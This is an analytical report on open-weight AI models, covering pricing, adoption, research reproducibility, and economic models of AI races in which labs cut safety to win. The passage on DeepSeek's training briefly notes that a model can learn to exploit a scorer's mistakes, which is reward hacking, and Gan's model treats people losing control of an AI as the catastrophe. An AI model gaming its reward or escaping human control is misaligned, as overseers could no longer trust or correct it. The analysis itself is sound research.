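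According to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, developers have been replacing expensive frontier models with cheaper open ones for easier tasks, as the signatories of the July letter recommended. Because open models are cheaper, their share of tokens is larger than their share of spending. In 2025, when they handled a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens, they brought in only about 4% of its revenue.

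The four companies lost share, but their closed models still handled nearly forty times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January 2025. Open models therefore grew mostly by taking on new work, as one would expect if they widened use, but this doesn't prove that they did. Some of the new customers may have moved to OpenRouter from other services. AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, also use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question, so a hundredfold rise in tokens means much less than a hundredfold rise in useful work.

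### What adopters have done with open models

In the House committees' case studies, Airbnb and DoorDash ran open models inside their own services, while Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, turned one into a product, Composer 2. Without the model's weights, Anysphere would have needed the developer's agreement to do this.

Taboga cites a report that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Taboga also quotes one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek.

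All these companies already had engineers and budgets for AI, so their cases show that open models made AI cheaper or easier to adapt, but not that they brought AI to anyone who lacked it. The people most likely to have gained access for the first time are those who cannot afford a paid service or are not allowed to send their data to one. They tend to run small models on their own computers, where nobody counts their use. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, after nearly doubling in a year, which is indirect evidence that there are many such people.

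### How competing hosts lower the price

Suppose a host rents a server for $20 an hour and produces 40 million tokens an hour with an open model, at a cost of 50 cents per million tokens. If it charges $2 per million, a second host with the same server can charge $1, win its customers and still make a profit. The first host then has to cut its price too, and the two can keep undercutting each other until the price is only a little above 50 cents. A host that learns to produce 80 million tokens an hour can undercut its rivals until they match its output. Neither host has to recover the cost of training the model, because the developer has already paid it.

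By default, OpenRouter spreads requests for a model among the hosts that offer it and favours the cheaper ones, so a host that cuts its price quickly gains business. At the time of Nagle and Yue's study, 16 hosts offered DeepSeek V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five outlets sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was only -0.23. Causation may also run in both directions, because hosts may prefer models that are cheap to run. The gap between open and closed prices is stronger evidence, though part of that gap arose because the most capable models were closed.

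Competition between hosts works less well for very large models because fewer companies have the machines to serve them. Taboga compared prices around the time of Kimi K3's launch in July 2026. The last column gives the cost of running each model through all the tests in Artificial Analysis's main index.

| Model | Weights | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the tests |
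|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

Kimi K3 was cheaper than the strongest closed models, but by much less than 87%. It used about twice as many tokens as the median model to finish the tests, so its price per token made it look cheaper than it was. Moonshot set the price before it published the weights, when no other host could undercut it. The cheapest model in the table, xAI's Grok, was closed, so low prices do not always depend on openness.

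### Whether open releases cut closed models' prices

Supporters of openness also expect closed developers to lower their prices when a good open model appears. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, writes that each major open release has brought measurable price cuts from closed competitors. Du's main evidence is that the market has become less concentrated.

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four companies scores 2,500. Du estimates that the index for AI model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% over the same period, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%.

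Du had no sales figures and estimated market shares indirectly, so the concentration index is approximate. Du calls a market "highly concentrated" only when the index is above 2,500. The 2023 US merger guidelines set the threshold at 1,800, and by that standard the market is still highly concentrated. The four largest companies had an 81% share.

A less concentrated market is not evidence that open models cut prices. DeepSeek's gain accounts for at most 13 of the 31 percentage points that OpenAI lost, and other companies, including sellers of closed models, took the rest. Du found that prices began to fall faster around May 2024. DeepSeek released its very cheap V2 model that month, but OpenAI also launched GPT-4o at a sixth of GPT-4's original price. The two releases came too close together for one to have prompted the other. Du also had only 60 prices to work with, and tested many dates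 before keeping the one with the strongest result, which makes a chance pattern look more significant than it is.

According to Du, prices of cheap models have halved about every 1.1 years and prices of mid-range models about every 1.5 years, while prices of the most expensive models have followed no clear trend. Prices after the release of DeepSeek's R1 fit this pattern. R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI was charging $15 for its reasoning model o1. Eleven days later, OpenAI released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, at $1.10. OpenAI had announced o3-mini before R1 came out, so R1 could have affected its price but not the decision to release it. In February 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 at $75. If open models were holding down the prices of closed ones, they did so only for cheaper models.

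Taboga looked instead at how investors reacted to open releases. The S&P 500 index of American shares fell 1.5% after both R1 and Kimi K3, but the losses fell on different companies. Nvidia lost 17% after R1, because investors thought AI might need fewer chips, but only 4.6% after Kimi K3. The largest losses that Taboga recorded in July 2026 were at two Chinese developers of open models, Z.ai, which fell 35.1%, and MiniMax, which fell 17.1%. Futures contracts tracking Anthropic's value fell 1.8%, and those tracking OpenAI's fell 5%.

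Taboga argues that R1 gave investors new information about costs, while Kimi K3 added one more strong supplier at existing prices. The added competition hurt companies that sold little besides a similar model. Large American developers also sell applications, support, security guarantees and connections to customers' other software, which a rival doesn't give away by publishing weights. If investors had expected open models to make closed models' prices collapse, Anthropic and OpenAI should have been among the biggest losers.

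Other events may also have moved these share prices. Both releases came during earnings season, and the second coincided with renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga did not try to separate these effects and makes no claim about cause. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which turned out to be wrong in January 2025. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, as cheaper tokens led people to use many more of them.

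Closed developers seem to have responded to Kimi K3 more with better products than with lower prices. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index. A proper test of whether open releases lower closed models' prices would compare those prices after an open release with what they would otherwise have been. Neither Du nor Taboga attempts that comparison.

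### Why companies give models away

Low prices for open models will last only if companies keep paying to train them. At a conference in 2025, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," but Amazon published Ergo's weights a year later.

RedMonk describes several ways companies can recover the cost of open models. IBM gives away small models and sells consulting and software to the companies that use them, much as Nvidia sells chips and Alibaba sells cloud services. Google and Meta can pay for models with advertising revenue. Each of these companies gains when models are cheap, because customers then spend more on its other products and services.

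Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure whether such gains come soon after a release or later. They collected monthly data from July 2023 to October 2025 on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. They scored each model's openness on six features, including its licence, its training data and how easily others could adapt it, and measured its adoption by the number of derivative models people made from it.

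They assume that a company makes a model more open until the cost of going further equals the benefit. They write this as an equation:

Y = φX₁ + νX₂

Y is the cost of making the model slightly more open, which comes mostly from helping competitors. X₁ depends on how many more developers would adopt the model now, and φ is the value of each adopter to the company. X₂ depends on how much those adopters would improve the company's next model by finding flaws and sharing methods and data, and ν is the value of that improvement.

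The estimate of φ was small and not clearly different from zero, while that of ν was more than eight times its margin of error. Jamison and Yu conclude that immediate benefits cover less than half the cost of openness, and that companies publish models mainly to build a community that will make their later models better and more popular. Alibaba was the only company with a clear immediate gain, which fits its cloud business.

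Jamison and Yu's data support this conclusion less firmly than their estimates make it appear. Nobody outside the companies can observe what openness costs them, so Jamison and Yu inferred it. They assumed that φ was 2.5, chose the costs that best reproduced the companies' actual decisions, and then used those costs to estimate φ again, which gave 0.03. When they fed the new value back into the calculation, the results did not converge. The link between adopters and better later models also rests on only 62 pairs of successive models, and a company with many adopters may improve its models for other reasons, such as having more money.

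If Jamison and Yu are right, cheap open models are an investment that companies expect to recover later. A company that has won its customers, or given up on winning them, has less reason to keep releasing open models. They also found that developers were less open with models close to the frontier, which are easier to sell. Users can rely on a model they have already downloaded staying cheap, but the next one may not be free.

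### Who still lacks access

Free weights help only people who can run them or pay someone else to. Jamison and Yu found that openness attracted many more adopters to weak models than to strong ones, and none to models above a certain quality. They think this is probably because people can run and adapt a weak model on their own machines but need rented servers for a strong one. Developers can run short of computing power too. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of announcing Kimi K3 because it could not serve them all.

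Skills are scarce too. Taboga notes that an organisation needs specialised staff to turn a model's weights into a dependable service, and ways to test the model and watch for failures. Most organisations would rather buy a finished product with technical support. They can buy one built on an open model, but they then depend on a supplier again, although that supplier is easier to replace.

Language coverage is harder to measure. Hugging Face found that people mostly use models and datasets from their own region, and that developers often choose the models that best represent their languages. This benefits countries such as South Korea, where the government has backed several companies to build national models. Speakers of languages without such a developer can adapt a foreign open model, which they might not be allowed to do with a closed one. But they need enough text in their language,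 and someone with the skills and computing power to train the model.

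## Whether sharing and rivalry speed up research

Supporters of open models expect published weights to help outsiders make discoveries that developers would not soon have made. Defenders of the AI race expect rivalry to make everyone work faster. AI research has accelerated while developers shared models and competed with one another, but researchers also gained far more money and computing power at the same time. The pace of progress therefore cannot show which of these caused the acceleration.

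### What researchers need the weights for

Scientists check results by repeating experiments, but with a closed model they can do this only while the developer keeps offering the same version. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) studied how eight language models break down prompts. A month after the researchers took their measurements, the provider withdrew four of the eight. Ten of the fifteen models the researchers had originally named are no longer available, so nobody can run the study as they designed it.

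Some of the lost models came from DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), which publish weights. The researchers had called these two families inaccessible in an earlier version of the study. They now think their time limit may have cut off models that reason at length before answering, but they cannot check, because the provider has retired those versions too. Open weights prevent such losses only if somebody keeps a copy and can run it, since a researcher who rents an open model from a host can lose access to it as easily as to a closed one.

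*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) found that papers' code had become easier to run since 2023, but that problems with model versions and access had become more common, mainly because of closed services. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) warns that careful reporting of versions and prompts may not be enough to reproduce a study once the developer retires the model.

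Retired models explain only some of the failures to reproduce results. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) began with 69 articles that used OpenAI's services and could reproduce only two, both partly. The obstacles were largely the same as in other empirical software research, so open weights alone would not have made most of these articles reproducible.

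Researchers also need weights to look inside a model, because a closed service returns only its answers. Even comparing two closed models is sound "only in principle", according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), because researchers must first establish which versions they tested and what caused the difference. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) credits open models with helping researchers find weaknesses in safeguards, train models to behave more safely and run models faster. Developers can study their own closed models in the same ways, so these examples show that outsiders contributed, but not how long the discoveries would have taken without them.

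Having a model's weights also lets researchers adapt it and run it cheaply. *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (Glenn and Samuel, 2026) describes software that uses a language model to answer questions an ordinary database cannot, such as which customer complaints concern engines. The software first uses ordinary database filters to discard irrelevant rows, then restricts the model to valid kinds of answer. Using Google's small open model Gemma 4 on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card, it completed a set of tests for $0.58, compared with an average of $226.64 for other systems using Gemini. One group in this field had reported spending $10,167.80 on Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash for its published experiments alone.

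The system matched or beat the closed alternatives in 57% of comparisons, but did worse with images and audio. The 390-fold saving comes from the software as well as the model, and the open model's cost includes only the graphics card rental. Still, a student can afford to repeat a 58-cent experiment many times.

### How DeepSeek's recipe spread

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known example of a published method that other groups reused. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) traces it to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a technique DeepSeek researchers published in 2024. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same problem and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and only one of four answers is right, the average is 0.25. Training then makes answers like the right one more likely, because it scored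 0.75 above average, and answers like the wrong ones less likely, because each scored 0.25 below.

DeepSeek first applied GRPO to its V3 model without worked examples written by people. Simple rules scored each answer for accuracy and format. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to score answers, because a model in training can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes instead of solving the problem.

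To make R1, the company then added a small set of worked examples at the start of training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a few thousand examples taught the model a consistent format and stopped it from mixing languages or repeating itself. DeepSeek also reported two methods that had failed, which could save other groups from trying them.

The guide calls R1 "fully open-source", but DeepSeek withheld the model's training data and detailed settings (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Early attempts to fill these gaps included those by Hugging Face, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and the University of California, Berkeley, whose TinyZero project focused on doing so cheaply (*How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities*, 2025).

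Other groups copied DeepSeek's method of distilling smaller reasoning models from R1's solutions. The table compares some of these projects with DeepSeek's own. Each started from a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the scores are percentages on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition.

| Project | Training examples | Data published | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
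| DeepSeek | 800,000 | No | 72.6 |
| AM | 1.4 million | Yes | 72.7 |
| Light-R1 | about 79,000 | Yes | 73.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | Yes | 57.1 |

Light-R1 matched DeepSeek with about a tenth of the examples by choosing harder problems. Its developers collected a million mathematics problems, had a small model attempt them, and gave R1 only the ones the small model usually got wrong. Hugging Face likewise found that training on 94,000 of its examples worked better than training on a larger set, possibly because the additional examples were too easy.

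These groups needed Alibaba's weights as well as DeepSeek's description, because few of them could have afforded to train a 32-billion-parameter model from scratch. Outsiders combined the two rival companies' published work within about three months. But they were reproducing a known result, and the models in the table matched only DeepSeek's smaller models, not R1 itself.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. Many of the projects took problems from the same public collection. Light-R1's developers found that several published datasets contained questions from MATH-500, a common mathematics test. A model trained on that data could score well because it had already seen the questions. Zhang and colleagues found that only two of the projects reported proper checks for this overlap.

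### Which models scientists use

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million full-text scientific articles to find out which models researchers choose. The search had four steps:

1. A program found the names of AI models and grouped them into families, such as GPT and Qwen.
2. For names with other meanings, such as Llama and Falcon, a trained classifier decided whether the article meant the AI model.
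3. A second classifier decided whether the researchers had used the model or only mentioned it.
4. A third removed statements in which authors disclosed using AI to help write the article.

A DeepSeek model labelled 1,500 passages to train each of the first two classifiers, after being checked against 150 hand-labelled passages. The second classifier matched the labels 89% of the time in tests. The search found 157,446 articles from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model.

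About 40% of these articles used only one family of models. Dunivin considers these the better guide to researchers' preferences, since articles that use several families often do so to compare them. The table gives the percentage of articles that used each family in the first half of 2026.

| Family | Articles using one family | Articles using several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed) | 44.2 | 64.6 |
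| Qwen | 22.0 | 62.1 |
| Llama | 8.6 | 41.3 |
| Gemini (closed) | 6.2 | 32.9 |
| Claude (closed) | 4.0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek | 3.0 | 26.2 |
| Mistral | 0.8 | 12.1 |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0 | 87.2 |

In 2023, 80.9% of the articles that used a single model family used GPT. Open models have since taken much of that share, mostly because of Qwen. Qwen makes up half of the open-weight choices in these articles, and Chinese families together make up 60.5%. Llama's share fell from 12% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026.

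After adjustment for field and date, researchers at Chinese institutions chose a Chinese open model in 37.1% of cases in 2026, compared with 9.2% for articles with no identifiable link to China. For other open models, the shares were 15% and 18.5%. Dunivin concludes that scientists are not turning to open models out of a commitment to open science, because researchers in China should then also have used Llama and Mistral more than others did. They may prefer Qwen because of its price, its ability in Chinese or its use by colleagues. Still, articles with no identifiable link to China accounted for about two-fifths of the growth in the use of open models.

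The comparison between countries is less certain than the overall count because it requires knowing where the authors work. Dunivin had that information for 82% of the articles using closed families but only about half of those using Qwen. Because the study counts whole families, an article counts as open-weight whether its authors kept a copy of the weights or paid a service to run the model. Only researchers who kept the weights can be sure of repeating the experiment. The study also doesn't show whether choosing an open model made research faster or better.

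### How people outside laboratories adapt models

Much adaptation of open models never appears in scientific articles. Lee and colleagues studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own computers. They collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, sorted them by topic with software, and closely read 134 of the most discussed.

Members often shared something useful but incomplete, and others supplied what was missing. One member published a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM and its method, but could not afford to train larger versions. Others donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and published compressed copies for ordinary computers. When updates to the software for running models repeatedly made old files unusable, members supported a common file format, GGUF. One member also made a separate version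 of the popular program llama.cpp to give people a more stable option.

Earlier evidence showed that outsiders contribute almost nothing to the original repositories of open models. Forum posts suggest that they cooperate instead on derivatives and on tools that everyone needs. Low running costs encourage them to experiment. One member estimated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest service. That comparison leaves out the equipment, and another member calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices.

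Lee and colleagues chose posts with many comments, so they would have missed projects that nobody joined. A single researcher coded all the posts. Members also complained that people released compressed models and other tools without testing them properly. The study is therefore better evidence of how amateurs build on one another's work than of how good the results are.

### What rivalry did to structural biology

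The best evidence on rivalry comes from structural biology. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive suits the question because it records standard measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data and shows when several teams were working on the same protein.

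Scientists want to be first because runners-up get less recognition. Hill and Stein found that runners-up were nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations (reported in Kellogg Insight, 2025).

Hill and Stein predicted how often scientists would cite each protein structure, using only facts known before the work began, such as the organism the protein came from. They called this prediction the project's potential. Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60% more likely to become races than projects at the 10th. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

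Important proteins might also be harder to study, which could explain the lower quality without any racing. Hill and Stein therefore used a comparison group of publicly funded "structural genomics" teams, which aim to cover many kinds of protein and rarely compete to publish. If difficulty were the whole explanation, these teams' work should have worsened just as much on important proteins. In simplified form, Hill and Stein estimated:

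Y = α + βP + λN + δ(P × N)

Y is the quality of a structure and P is its potential. N is 1 for ordinary laboratories and 0 for structural genomics teams. β measures how quality changes with potential for the structural genomics teams, and δ measures how much more it changes with potential for ordinary laboratories. λ allows for a general difference between the two groups.

The estimate of δ was −0.0121 standard deviations for each point of potential. High- and low-potential projects were 32 points apart, so competition lowered quality by about 0.4 standard deviations (32 × 0.0121). By the same calculation, competition reduced time by more than four months. Hill and Stein consider the quality estimate conservative because structural genomics teams may have felt some competition too.

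In one of Hill and Stein's simpler comparisons, protein structures from observed races were only 0.018 standard deviations worse than the rest, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They argue that scientists respond to the risk of a race, and that observed races are a poor measure of that risk. They therefore used the fact that human proteins attract more competition, and found larger effects. That method assumes that structures of human proteins differ in quality from others only because of competition, which nobody can prove.

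A survey experiment avoided this problem by assigning the competition at random. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those told that a rival was probably working on it expected to finish in 11 months, while those told that a rival was unlikely expected to take 17. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of precautions. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed answered similarly. But fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted across those fields replied, and what people say they would do may differ from what they do.

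Rivalry therefore sped up individual projects, but not necessarily scientific progress. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new experiment with a newly grown crystal. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. They do not recommend less competition overall, since competition may also make scientists work harder.

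Hill and Stein expect similar results in fields where people agree on which projects matter, lose out by finishing second and produce better work when they take longer. AI developers largely agree on which abilities matter, and being first brings attention and customers. Whether taking longer produces better AI models is less certain, because a model can improve suddenly with a new idea or more computing power.

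The harm from rushing also depends on whether the next team can build on the first team's work. Hill and Stein contrast protein structures with a 1960 survey of proteins in bird eggs, which another scientist could have extended without repeating any of it. The projects that followed R1 could build on it in a similar way, using its published method and answers. Correcting a flaw in a model's main training can mean training again, much as improving a protein structure based on a poor crystal can mean repeating the work. Sharing can make a rushed result easier to improve, but it does not remove the reason to rush. Structural biologists raced even though most journals had required them to publish their data since 1999.

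### The race for attention on Hugging Face

Liu, Kang and Yang (2026), in *Racing to Release*, applied Hill and Stein's ideas to open AI models. They took the 100 most downloaded base models from each month of 2024 and followed the derivatives that other people published within a year. After removing models with very few downloads and likes, they had 66,935 derivatives of 805 base models. They measured a derivative's success by its number of likes on Hugging Face.

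Liu and colleagues estimated that a derivative received about 0.11% fewer likes for each day between the base model's release and its own, or roughly 10% fewer after 100 days. Crowding had a smaller effect. If twice as many derivatives of the same base model appeared in the same week, each received about 4.5% fewer likes.

These estimates compare derivatives with similar numbers of downloads. When Liu and colleagues analysed each month separately, the link with delay was negative in 11 of the 12 months, so a few unusual models probably did not cause it.

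A more serious problem is that early derivatives had longer to collect likes, because Liu and colleagues counted all likes up to 3 February 2026. If a base model was published in mid-June 2024, a derivative published the same day had nearly 600 days to collect likes, while one published 100 days later had about 500. Comparing models with similar downloads corrects for some of this difference, since downloads also build up over time, but probably not all of it. A better test would count the likes each derivative received in its first 30 days.

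Likes are also a weak measure of quality. People may like a model because it is new, has a famous name or appeared in a newsletter, and they can do so without running it. If likes did measure quality, the finding would conflict with Hill and Stein's account, in which taking longer improves the work. It makes more sense as evidence of an incentive to hurry, since developers who publish early seem to get more attention. The data do not show that developers hurried or that their models were worse, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the models' performance or safety.

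### Separating sharing from money

None of this evidence isolates the effect of sharing. The groups that reproduced R1's results needed computing power as well as DeepSeek's method, and they worked while investors were pouring money into AI. Scientists adopted Qwen as it became better and cheaper, and Dunivin could not separate the effect of those improvements from the effect of anyone being able to download it. The effects of rivalry and sharing are also hard to separate. OpenAI's o1 showed competitors that long reasoning worked, and DeepSeek's paper then showed everyone else a way to achieve it.

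An experiment could separate sharing from budgets. A funder could choose 400 research teams and divide them by lottery into four groups:

| Group | Extra computing power | Weights of a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes |

All the teams could use the closed model through its ordinary service. After two years, scientists who did not know which group each team was in would count the findings that other laboratories had replicated. Comparing groups 2 and 4 would show how much the weights help teams that have extra computing power. Comparing groups 1 and 3 would show how much they help teams without it, which may be very little.

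A developer would have to trust 200 teams with its weights, and a leak would end the experiment. The experiment also wouldn't measure how much teams benefit from one another's derivatives and tools, which users of r/LocalLLaMA depend on. To measure that, the funder would have to assign whole research topics, rather than single teams, to the groups.

Companies' decisions allow an easier but weaker test. Meta did not publish the weights of its 2026 model, Muse Spark, so researchers could compare progress on topics that had relied on Llama with progress on similar topics that had relied on Qwen, before and after that decision. If work on the Llama topics slowed, that would support the case for sharing. If it didn't, researchers might have moved to Qwen, which would mean they need some good open models but not any particular company's.

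Researchers could use a comparison like Hill and Stein's to test whether rivalry lowers the quality of AI models. Hill and Stein's comparison group was structural genomics teams, which didn't need to publish first. Ai2 could fill that role because it is a nonprofit that develops models without needing to win customers. Independent testers could check whether companies' models have more defects than Ai2's, and whether the gap is wider for the kinds of model that most companies are competing to build. The comparison would have to allow for Ai2's smaller budget, which could also cause defects.

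## Whether sharing models calms or intensifies a race

The biologists Hill and Stein studied rushed because a rival might publish first. An AI developer that shares its work could weaken that motive, since being first is worth less when everyone soon has the same result. But sharing also helps rivals catch up, and a developer with rivals close behind may not dare to stop and test. Economists and philosophers have studied both effects with mathematical models of races. They have little evidence from real AI development to check the models against, so their conclusions depend heavily on the models' assumptions.

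### Why teams give up safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, builds the AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, skill usually decides the race, so a team gains little by reducing safety.

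Teams also mind losing. Their enmity, e, is 0 if they would be just as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed themselves, and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad to them as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε, weighs two effects:

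1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team loses e if somebody else built it. The gain is εse/µ.
2. The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and a disaster is now more likely by ε in that case. The loss is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which gives a safety level of s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, they take every precaution. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win and so gives less weight to the disaster it might cause.

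Knowing more about one another usually makes the teams less careful. If all teams can see each other's skill, the leader's safety level is proportional to its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. That is not worth the extra risk once the leader has cut its own safety to Δ/e, so the leader settles at that level.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to races in which µ is 2. The last three columns give the probability of a disaster.

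| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

There are exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's skill can be safer than teams that know only their own. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own skill, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only unskilled teams take risks and a larger field is less likely to have an unskilled winner.

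In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the leader becomes less careful when teams know each other's capabilities and when rivals are close behind. Publishing a strong model contributes to both, because it shows rivals what its developer can do and helps them catch up. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, which always reduces the danger in their model. If sharing revealed everyone's skill and halved enmity from 1 to 0.5, the risk would fall from 60% to 45% among five teams but rise from zero to 23% between two. Whether sharing calms this race therefore depends on the number of teams and on how much goodwill sharing creates, which nobody has measured.

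### Which kinds of openness tighten a race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom uses "openness" to mean the prompt release of all code and the free publication of methods and ideas, which is more than most open-weight developers offer today. If every developer had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would work close to the frontier.

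Bostrom's main worry is that the leader in a close race cannot pause to work on safety. Suppose making a new AI controllable takes six months of work that nobody can do until the rest of the system is finished. A developer two years ahead can do that work and keep its lead, but one only weeks ahead would lose it, perhaps to someone less careful. Having more rivals also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. The same problem arises if safety makes an AI slower. A developer far ahead might accept a safe system that runs at a hundredth of the speed, but one in a close race would fall behind.

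Bostrom weighs some benefits of openness against this. Outsiders can correct a developer's wishful thinking about safety. It is easier to be wrong about safety than about performance, because performance tests give quicker feedback. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will control advanced AI. And developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety.

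Bostrom therefore judges each kind of openness separately:

| What developers share | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Good, if it does not reveal too much else |
| Goals, plans and how the organisation makes decisions | Generally good, because it builds trust and favours projects with widely shared aims |
| Current capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, because society can prepare better but rivals may race harder |
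| Scientific ideas and source code | Probably good early on, but risky close to very advanced AI |

The effect of sharing ideas and code depends on timing. Anything published many years before very advanced AI arrives would have spread by then anyway, so early publication does little to make the final stage of the race closer. A developer could start open and close later, but then its early openness would not be a promise to keep sharing, and rivals would have no reason to relax. Meta published Llama but kept Muse Spark closed, which shows how easily a developer can make that switch.

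Open weights do not fit neatly into the table because they share the results of a developer's work, computing power and data, but may reveal little about how it trained the model. Rivals can use the released model immediately, but they still need their own methods and chips to build the next one.

### How much it matters to be first

Developers have reason to race only if being first brings an advantage. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that latecomers often have the advantage. They can use the leader's research without paying for it, learn from its customers and wait until the rules are clear. The paper therefore presents its warning about competition as a pessimistic scenario, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

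Safe AI development can be treated as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all took care but each is tempted not to. Companies cooperate more easily when they trust one another, gain a lot by cooperating and lose a lot if nobody does. They also cooperate more easily when they gain little by cheating and lose little if others cheat.

Openness can make cooperation easier or harder. If everyone publishes, the shared gains are larger and cheating brings only a short head start. A company that publishes while its rivals do not gives them its work and gets nothing in return, so it has more to lose by cooperating alone.

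Competition can also make products safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes business from the others. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than would maximise the agencies' combined profits. The developer may spend too little, because its fees recover only part of the benefit its safety work brings to the agencies.

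By the same reasoning, a developer that gives its weights away collects no fees, so it has even less reason to spend on safety, though its users can do their own safety training. Tsoy limits the result to ordinary errors, such as a travel agency's bad advice, where the customer can leave. People harmed by a catastrophe may never have been anyone's customers.

### Gan's model of a shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) found that complete and immediate publication could remove the reason to race. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models several labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more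 capable and serving customers.

A lab that does more research reaches the end of the period sooner but has less time to learn about safety. This risks a catastrophe, such as people losing control of an AI, which would destroy every lab's prospects even if it happened at only one. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning it.

Gan measures danger as a hazard that adds up over time. A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means 75%. The value of a month, V, is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces H. In symbols:

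V = H′(x)/τ(x)

Here x is the share of computing power a lab spends on research, H′(x) is the hazard added by a little more research, and τ(x) is the number of months that the extra research saves. If V is 8.3% a month when H is 1.39, one more month of delay reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

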